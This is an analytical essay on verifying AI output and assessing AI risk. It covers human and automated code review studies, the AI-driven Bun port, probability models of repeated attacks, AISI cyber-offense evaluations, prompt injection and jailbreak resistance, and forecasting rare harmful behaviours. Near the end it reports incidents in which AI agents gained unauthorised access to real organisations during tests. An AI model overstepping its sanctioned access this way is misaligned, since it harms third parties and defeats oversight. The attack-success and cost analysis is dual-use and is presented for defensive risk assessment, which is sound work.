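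These predictions follow from the assumption that human oversight can't grow as fast as computing power. They are also partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution instead of human verification once someone turns it into a measurable procedure, such as a software test. Human verification therefore includes only the checks that nobody has yet automated.

Verification also takes time for each new reader. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Agents that cite the source of each figure could therefore save time for everyone who relies on their work.

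### Automating the checks

The main objection to these models is that checking is getting cheaper too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an AI agent designed a verifier about 70% as good as a human expert's in 5% of the time. The agent also found improvements when it started from the expert's best version. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts.

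Automated checks can be expensive relative to the answers they check. *Sherlock* (2025) found that a single verifier could multiply the cost of producing an answer by up to 53 and the time by up to 29. But GPT-5's usage fees on GDPval were only about 76 cents per task, so a 53-fold increase would bring the cost to about $40, less than half the cost of the expert's review.

Accuracy is the harder problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a weak verifier ruins large-scale automated work in mathematics, because false intermediate results pile up and later steps build on them. The paper recommends using more computing for verification and rejecting as many wrong proofs as possible while limiting how many correct ones are lost. Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI systems check one another, shared blind spots can make the results look more reliable than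 they are.

An AI reviewer can also check too little. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, each with nine figures that the model could look up in company filings. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions stated the true rate, no wrong figures remained in the finished briefs. When they stated a rate of 3%, the reviewer usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that revealed it, so the failures came from not looking. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified didn't solve the problem.

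The hotel therefore needs people to measure how often wrong quotes get past the automated check before it can drop human review. In Lijo's example, skipping human review is worthwhile only if the error rate is below 0.85%, and confirming that requires people to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

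## Field studies of human review

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it.) The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and by April 2026 about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

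*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

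### What happened to review

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Applying the published percentages to that growth gives these approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
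| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI tools filled much of the gap, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

An approval without comment isn't always careless, since a reviewer who reads closely and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves without reading. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approvals without comment roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers had no additional time for detailed work.

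A study by He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. They received 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision than the others, so the delay probably came more from reading and discussion than from rework.

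Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025. Waits then shortened because the company sent fewer changes through detailed review, which remained slower than before the surge. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

Open-source projects show a milder version of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that publish AI software, reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably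 people who run many agents at once, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

### Why flat revert rates don't settle the question of quality

The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that thinner review did not let many more bad changes through. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But the volume of pull requests tripled, so about five times as many went unmerged.

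The merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the review process has changed. Reverts are better evidence, but the revert records fit at least three explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for, human reviewers may never have caught many of the errors that lead to reverts, or the errors may not have surfaced yet.

At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers also opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They did find that developers opened more bug fixes in the same project within one or two weeks of merging AI-written work, but developers also opened more new features, and the difference between the two increases was negligible. This check misses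 faults that a colleague fixed or that took a month to appear.

It is also uncertain how much of the extra output AI caused. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, using coworkers whose AI use did not change to estimate the general trend. The average effect was about 22% after adjusting for the calendar month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, and their main estimate at April 2026 usage is 46%. They regard the company as close to a best case.

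### Much more code, a few more releases

More pull requests at one company don't show that more software reached users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed over 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through the stages between writing code and publishing it. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

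| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents supervised in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The headline figures, a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, are sums of the effects of successive generations of tools. The 180% includes 34 points from agents that work unattended, while the 30% includes nothing from them because they don't publish releases themselves. The sums combine developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with others who adopted agents in 2025, so they don't describe what happened to any one group.

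To estimate each effect, Demirer and colleagues matched every adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately. The main risk is that people adopt new tools just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool appear to increase output. To test for this, the researchers applied the method to Docker, a packaging tool without AI. Commits rose by 23% in the long run, far less than the 109% for supervised agents.

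The estimate for releases is less certain. It includes only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about one in six of the Claude Code users. Releases rose 29% for that group, but hardly at all for users of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI doesn't speed up. In their model, suppose that output at one stage grows by a factor A while human work at the next stage stays the same. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete results, output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

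(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

This never exceeds 1.59, however large A becomes. Applying it at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases shows that unlimited code would increase releases by at most about 9%. Autocomplete, which more than tripled the amount of code, has already roughly reached that limit. Supervised agents increased releases by more, probably because they also help with the later stages.

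The model doesn't separate review from the other human work between code and release, which includes design, testing, coordination and deciding what to publish. The study doesn't measure the time spent on any of these. Agents also write wordier code, which inflates the first row of the table, although wordiness can't explain why pull requests rose more than releases. A release may also come months after the code is written.

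App store data show the same pattern, but its cause is unclear. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. For Apple, use is measured by the number of ratings, because downloads aren't public. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to discover them, a problem that code review can't fix.

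### METR's trials with experienced developers

Randomised trials can avoid the problem that developers who adopt AI differ from those who don't. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI use randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. One participant's account on domenic.me lists 19 tasks, each expected to take up to two hours, such as updating a web-address parser to match a new standard.

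Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The recorded time covered the whole task, including any instructing, waiting and checking as well as writing code. In the earlier cost model's terms, working with AI and fixing its mistakes took longer than working alone. The result applies to early-2025 tools and people who knew their projects well.

For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both intervals include no effect (38% less to 9% more for returning developers, and 15% less to 9% more for new recruits).

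METR considers even these estimates unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one never completed any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The missing tasks were likely those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, estimated a 20% speedup using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

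The follow-up therefore makes it likely that AI now saves these developers time, but it can't establish how much, or whether checking became faster. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others reported that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI. METR has since also tried surveys, which METR (2026) calls a flawed complement because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

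### How many errors reviewers catch

None of these studies measures a detection rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds. Measuring it requires knowing where the errors were, which is harder than counting reviews.

How much the software company lost when people reviewed a smaller share of its pull requests depends on how many errors the reviewers caught. Suppose they caught 60% of the errors in the pull requests they reviewed. They would then have caught 53% of all errors when they reviewed 89% of pull requests, and 41% when they reviewed 68%. If the error rate per pull request stayed the same, people would miss about four times as many errors, mostly because there were three times as many pull requests. The AI reviewers would have to catch 21% of the errors that people missed to bring the share caught back to 53%. But if human reviewers caught 10% instead of 60%, the share of all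 errors they caught would fall only from 9% to 7%.

Overloaded reviewers may also catch less in the work they do review. He and colleagues cite a warning from older research on automation that people rely on a system too much when they can't keep up with supervising it. The increase in silent approvals is consistent with this warning, but better code could also explain it.

Errors in accepted work aren't enough to calculate the detection rate either. Reviewers accepted nine failures among the 30 merged performance fixes described earlier. Their detection rate would be 50% if they had also rejected nine failing fixes, and 90% if they had rejected 81.

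A company can measure how often its staff catch errors by planting known ones. If a hotel hides 100 wrong prices among its wedding quotes and staff find 80, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate for such errors is about 71% to 87%. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, and staff who know about the test will probably look harder than usual.

Another way to estimate detection rates is to have two people check the same quotes separately. Suppose the first finds 30 wrong quotes, the second finds 32, and 24 are on both lists. The first person found 24 of the second's 32, which suggests a detection rate of 75%. Likewise, the second person's rate is 80%. The estimated total is 30 × 32 / 24, or 40 wrong quotes, of which they found 38 between them. This assumes that the two people's mistakes are independent. If both overlook the same subtle errors, the method overestimates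 their detection rates.

### When tests replace reading: the Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser. In spring 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust because he was "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes in Bun" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is also a report on his employer's product.

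According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude working in parallel translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than 33 working weeks to read that much code, so line-by-line human review was impossible at this speed.

Other checks took its place. Every commit went through two adversarial reviews, which set out to find faults. After the translation, the Rust compiler still reported about 1,600 errors, roughly one for every 335 lines of the original code. Sumner had barred the agents from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool, so the reviews were done without a compiler. Some errors also appear only when all the parts are combined. Even so, the count shows that a mechanical check can find many errors after two rounds of review. Claude fixed the errors in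 about 12 hours.

Bun's existing tests then checked how the program behaved. Devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that the port took six days and that Sumner announced on May 9 that the Rust version passed 99.8% of the tests. He added that there was "a very high chance" he would throw all the code out.

Translation suits this method unusually well because the new program should do what the old one did. The tests existed before the agents began, and the old program's output can be used to check any case they don't cover. A hotel could check a translated booking system by running last year's requests through both versions and comparing the results. It couldn't do that for a new loyalty scheme, which has no old version to compare against. Much of the extra work at He and colleagues' company had the same limitation, since new features were among the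 fastest-growing types of pull request.

As with the patches that maintainers rejected, passing the tests doesn't show that the code is maintainable or that it works in untested cases. The Rust compiler helps with untested cases because it rejects many of the memory mistakes that cause crashes, except in code marked as unsafe.

By July 19, Willison had found the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, which runs on millions of devices. He repeats Sumner's verdict that "Boring is good", which suggests that few users noticed the switch. At that time, Bun itself had released the new version only in its test channel.

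A quiet rollout on that scale makes frequent, obvious failures unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the parts of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use, which other developers' programs may depend on. Comparing crash rates before and after the switch would test whether the port achieved what Sumner made it for.

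## Risk assessments: when one success is enough for an attacker

Suppose the hotel's booking agent correctly refuses 99% of messages asking for a refund on a stay that never took place. A fraudster who sends 100 such messages has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one refund.

The attacker succeeds at least once unless the defence holds every time, so the attacker's pass@k is always 1 minus the defender's pass^k. For a 95% chance of resisting all 100 messages, the agent can fall for at most about one message in 1,950. For 10,000 messages, the limit is about one in 195,000.

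The fraudster also needs no verifier, because he can tell that an attempt worked when the money arrives. He can therefore use all of his agent's best-of-k capability, while the hotel can use only the part of its own agent's that its checks can recover.

The 63% figure depends on every message having the same 1% chance of success. If one hotel in 100 runs an agent that always pays and the rest run agents that never do, sending 100 messages to one randomly chosen hotel has only a 1% chance of producing a payment. But a fraudster who doesn't care which hotel pays can find the weak one by writing to many hotels.

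### What a success costs

If tries are independent and the attacker can keep going, the expected cost of a success is the cost per try divided by the success rate. At ten cents a message and a 1% success rate, a refund costs the fraudster $10 on average. If the refund is worth $200, the fraud pays as long as a message costs less than $2. Making each message ten times as expensive therefore protects the hotel as much as cutting the success rate to a tenth.

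Recent attacks suggest that each attempt is getting cheaper. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to the agency, attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, although the weaknesses were not new and the AI tools gave attackers no capabilities that ordinary tools lacked.

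### When failures end the campaign

Now suppose that after each failed message there is a 5% chance that the hotel notices and blocks the fraudster for good. With p for the success rate of one try and d for the chance that a failure ends the campaign, the probability that he ever succeeds is:

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

In the refund example, the attacker's chance of succeeding before he is detected is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. He gets about 17 tries on average before he either succeeds or is detected, and each try has a 1% chance of success. The formula has the same form as the one for accepted accuracy, with detection in place of false acceptance.

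| Success rate per try | No detection | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% | First failure ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% | 36% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 68% | 30% |

Detection works best against unreliable attacks, so an attacker's single-attempt reliability matters a great deal when attempts can be detected. With a d of 5%, detection cuts the 1% attack's chance of eventually succeeding from 100% to 17%, but an attack that works 30% of the time still succeeds nine times in ten.

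Blocking the fraudster may also just slow him down. If he can start again under a new name for $5, each campaign costs him about $6.70 and succeeds 17% of the time, so a refund costs him about $40 instead of $10, which is still well below $200.

### When the attacker can't recognise success

Some attackers have no quick way to check whether a model's output is correct. A person following a model's instructions for a biology experiment can't tell whether the instructions are right just by reading them. Each try may take weeks, and after a failure the person may not know whether the instructions or their own technique was at fault. Even at one try a week, if each try has a 1% chance of success, the person would need 69 weeks to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

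A poor test makes things worse for such a person. If it accepts 90% of working results and 10% of failures, only about 8% of the results it accepts work. More tries don't raise that share, for the same reason as with the hotel's automatic check.

Models may supply some of the missing judgement. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some systems now beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. But a knowledge test has an answer key, so a high score doesn't show that a layperson using the same model could tell a good result from a bad one.

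### A simulated network attack in 32 steps

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a long cyberattack alone. Its simulation The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a small company's network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

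It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A score that records only complete successes would not show how far the failed attempts got.

As with the hotel booking, three successes in ten attempts give a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for the success rate. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would need three attempts if the rate were 65% and about 42 if it were 7%.

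A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished 6 of 10 attempts, with an interval from 26% to 88%. The increase from three successes to six could be due to chance. If nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial system that no model had completed before. Both results suggest an improvement, but neither gives a precise estimate of its size.

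Even the published success counts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones differ. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten attempts, whereas AISI's May post reports three.

These simulations had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose each completed step had a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then shut the attacker out permanently. All 32 steps would go unnoticed only 19% of the time, so one attempt by the April model would succeed about 6% of the time instead of 30%. A failed attempt of 18 steps would raise the alarm 60% of the time. Even with unlimited tries until someone noticed, the attacker would succeed only about 8% of the time. If the chance per step were 1%, an attacker with unlimited tries until detection would succeed about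 52% of the time.

So the risk depends heavily on a number that the test didn't measure. Real alarms also vary by step, and an alarm stops an attack only if someone acts on it.

### Zero Energy

By December 2026, two models were succeeding so consistently on a harder test that the number of attempts hardly mattered. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network's research systems in all 12 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

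Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI spent five months building the network with a security company and hadn't expected any public model to solve it in 2026. NCSC had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs put the true success rate on this network above 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were $429 and 42.6 hours. Since every completed run succeeded, the cost per success equals the average cost per run, which a few expensive runs could push above the median. If GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded once in ten runs at the same price, a success would have cost $1,680, which many criminals could also afford.

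AISI notes several limitations of the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the scores don't describe the public versions. The network had automatic protection software but no security team, and some Windows defences were off for technical reasons. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords.

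In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, asked all organisations to reconsider their risks. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

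Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. A GPT-6.2 Astra run of median length that began at 6 p.m. would finish shortly after 9 a.m. the next day, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A company that reads its alerts only during office hours would therefore benefit little from detecting an overnight attack.

### How many attempts a capability test needs

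Developers and governments use such tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. The answer can depend on how many attempts the testers make and how they count them.

AISI publishes counts such as 3 of 10, which let readers calculate a success rate and its uncertainty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports two kinds of score. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, the average success rate per attempt rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. On a set of 22 narrower challenges, Astra solved 20 at least once. The second result should worry a defender much more if Astra had two tries per challenge than if it had 100.

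Developers may compare such results with thresholds that don't specify a number of attempts. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, describes that level as meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. This description includes no success rate, so a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts could arguably meet it.

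The choice of k matters most when every attempt in a test fails. Ten failures in ten attempts rule out only success rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. Suppose a model's true success rate on some attack is 5%. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no successes and may report that the model can't do it. An attacker with $10,000 could afford 59 attempts at $168 each and would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

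A tester who wants real assurance needs many more attempts than the attacker. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's k tries will all fail at least 95% of the time, the tester needs about 58k failures in a row:

n / k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58

If the attacker can afford 100 tries, the tester needs about 5,800. At $168 each, they cost almost $1 million for a single attack on a single network. To rule out rare successes, testers therefore need evidence beyond repeated attempts, such as whether the failed attempts came close.

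AISI measures long-term progress with an 80% time horizon like METR's, which has the opposite bias from pass@k. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend. An 80% threshold is sensible for tracking progress but too strict for judging what an attacker could do. A model that completes an attack only 15% of the time falls far short of that threshold, yet it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

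The same measure limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under this limit, and on the sixth after AISI removed the limit. An attacker can pay for longer attempts as well as more attempts, so a report should give the budget per attempt along with k.

### Attack success by number of attempts

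An agent can also be the target of an attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file to make an agent that reads it act against its user's wishes. A developer that reports how often such attacks succeed should give the rate for several numbers of attempts, because a single rate doesn't show whether a few attacks work almost every time or many work occasionally.

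Here are three made-up agents that all give way 1% of the time on a single attempt. Each attacker keeps trying in the same situation, such as one agent set up for one kind of work:

| How the weakness is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally over all situations | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Unevenly: Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 7.0% | 22% |
| Entirely in 1% of situations | 1% | 1% | 1% |

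The third agent's developer could find the few bad situations and fix them. The first agent has no such situations to fix, so only a lower success rate per attempt would help. A reader can't use a published single-attempt rate to tell the two agents apart.

The relevant k also depends on how many agents read the attacker's text. An email to one hotel's agent may give the attacker only one attempt. If 10,000 agents visit a single web page, the attacker gets 10,000 attempts, and at a 1% success rate the page would deceive about 100 of them.

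AISI has also reported resistance to attack as the time testers need instead of the number of attempts. According to its December 2025 trends report, which Computer Weekly covered, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works for many different requests) rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. The testers could still get past every system in some way.

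The time testers need for a first success is closer to what a defender wants to know than the chance of success in a fixed number of independent tries, because skilled people learn from each failure. But that time depends on who does the testing, and it covers only the first success. An attacker who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it with almost no effort until the developer notices and blocks it, so several hours of work may lead to thousands of successes.

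### Whether best-of-k overstates the danger

The case for judging dangerous capabilities by best-of-k is that the tester doesn't know how many tries attackers will make, and underestimating a capability may do far more harm than overestimating it. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers after release, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

Critics can object that few real attackers get the free, unlimited and unobserved tries that such a score assumes. The calculations above support this objection where detection is good. If each step has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the April model's chance of ever completing the 32-step attack falls from near certainty to about 8%.

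Whether this objection holds depends on where the failures happen. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of a system fails unobserved, so d is zero until the first real attempt. Best-of-k is then a fair measure of the preparation, but a poor measure of the final attack on a live network, where the first attempt may be the only one that goes unnoticed.

The company that runs the model may also detect failed attempts from suspicious requests and close the account behind them, which raises d even if the target detects nothing. Open-weight models lack this protection because anyone can download them and run them privately. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that such models trail the most advanced ones by four to six months and expects them to reach Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. In 2025, AISI had estimated the lag at six to ten months.

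Best-of-k can also understate what an attacker could achieve. AISI says that better software around the model, larger budgets or human guidance could improve on its results. Attackers can change their approach after each failure, whereas pass@k assumes that every attempt starts fresh. An evaluator who treats pass@10 as the worst case may therefore underestimate the risk for an unwatched system, and may overestimate it for a well-guarded one.

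A better assessment would report the success rate per attempt, the cost per attempt and the chance of detection separately. A bank with a security team on duty all night and a small hotel without one could then each substitute their own figures. The test ranges AISI has described so far provide only the first two, but it plans tests with active monitoring and real-time response, which could provide the third.

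Defenders can make repeated attempts too. Suppose a system has one flaw, which an AI agent finds in 1% of its runs. An attacker who makes 100 runs has a 63% chance of finding it. If the owner makes 100 runs first and fixes the flaw if the agent finds it, the attacker's chance falls to 23%. If the owner makes 300 runs first, it falls to 3%. The owner can run these tests without fear of detection, but has to fix any flaws found and repeat the tests whenever the system changes.

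### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A developer can't make billions of test requests before release, but its users may make that many afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a much smaller test to predict the failures that would appear only at that scale.

Jones and colleagues start by replacing the pass/fail result of each request with the probability that the model complies, which they call the request's elicitation probability. A model that refuses a dangerous request ten times out of ten may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In most of their experiments, they could directly calculate the model's probability of writing a particular harmful answer, so they didn't have to sample thousands of answers to measure it.

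They then look at the most dangerous requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n requests. They assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power law in n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. They fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one request in 100 has more than a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, and one in 1,000 has more than a 0.1% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying 6.91 by 0.75 twice, once for each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, gives 3.89, which corresponds to a probability of 2%. Based on a test with 1,000 requests, the worst of 100,000 would thus be expected to get a harmful answer about once in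 50 tries.

Many requests that are each very unlikely to get a harmful answer can together carry a large risk. If each of 100,000 requests has a 0.001% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this aggregate risk, which is 1 minus the product of every request's probability of not getting a harmful answer.

Tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mainly with Claude models from 2024. When the method used 900 requests to predict the worst among 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, its average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The simpler method underestimated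 the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Some forecasts were off by far more than the average. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. These forecasts can warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release, but a low forecast is weak evidence that one won't.

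In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted any answer that contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time. It also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, although a model's answers may differ from what it does as an agent.

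The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, while going from thousands of requests to billions is an increase of about a million times. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and the simulated deployment from the same pool of requests, whereas real attackers change their requests when they fail and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000 if the incidents were independent. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 runs would contain no incidents about 98% of the time.

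In the other case, AISI's *Incident Report* describes a single cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times. In ten of those runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, a rate almost 4,000 times Anthropic's.

The two counts use different definitions and models, so their ratio doesn't show which company or model is safer. The conditions also differed. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's runs were supposed to be sealed off, and the incidents happened where a configuration error had left a way out. AISI would have learned almost nothing about its own challenge from a forecast based on the sealed runs, even if the curve fitted well.
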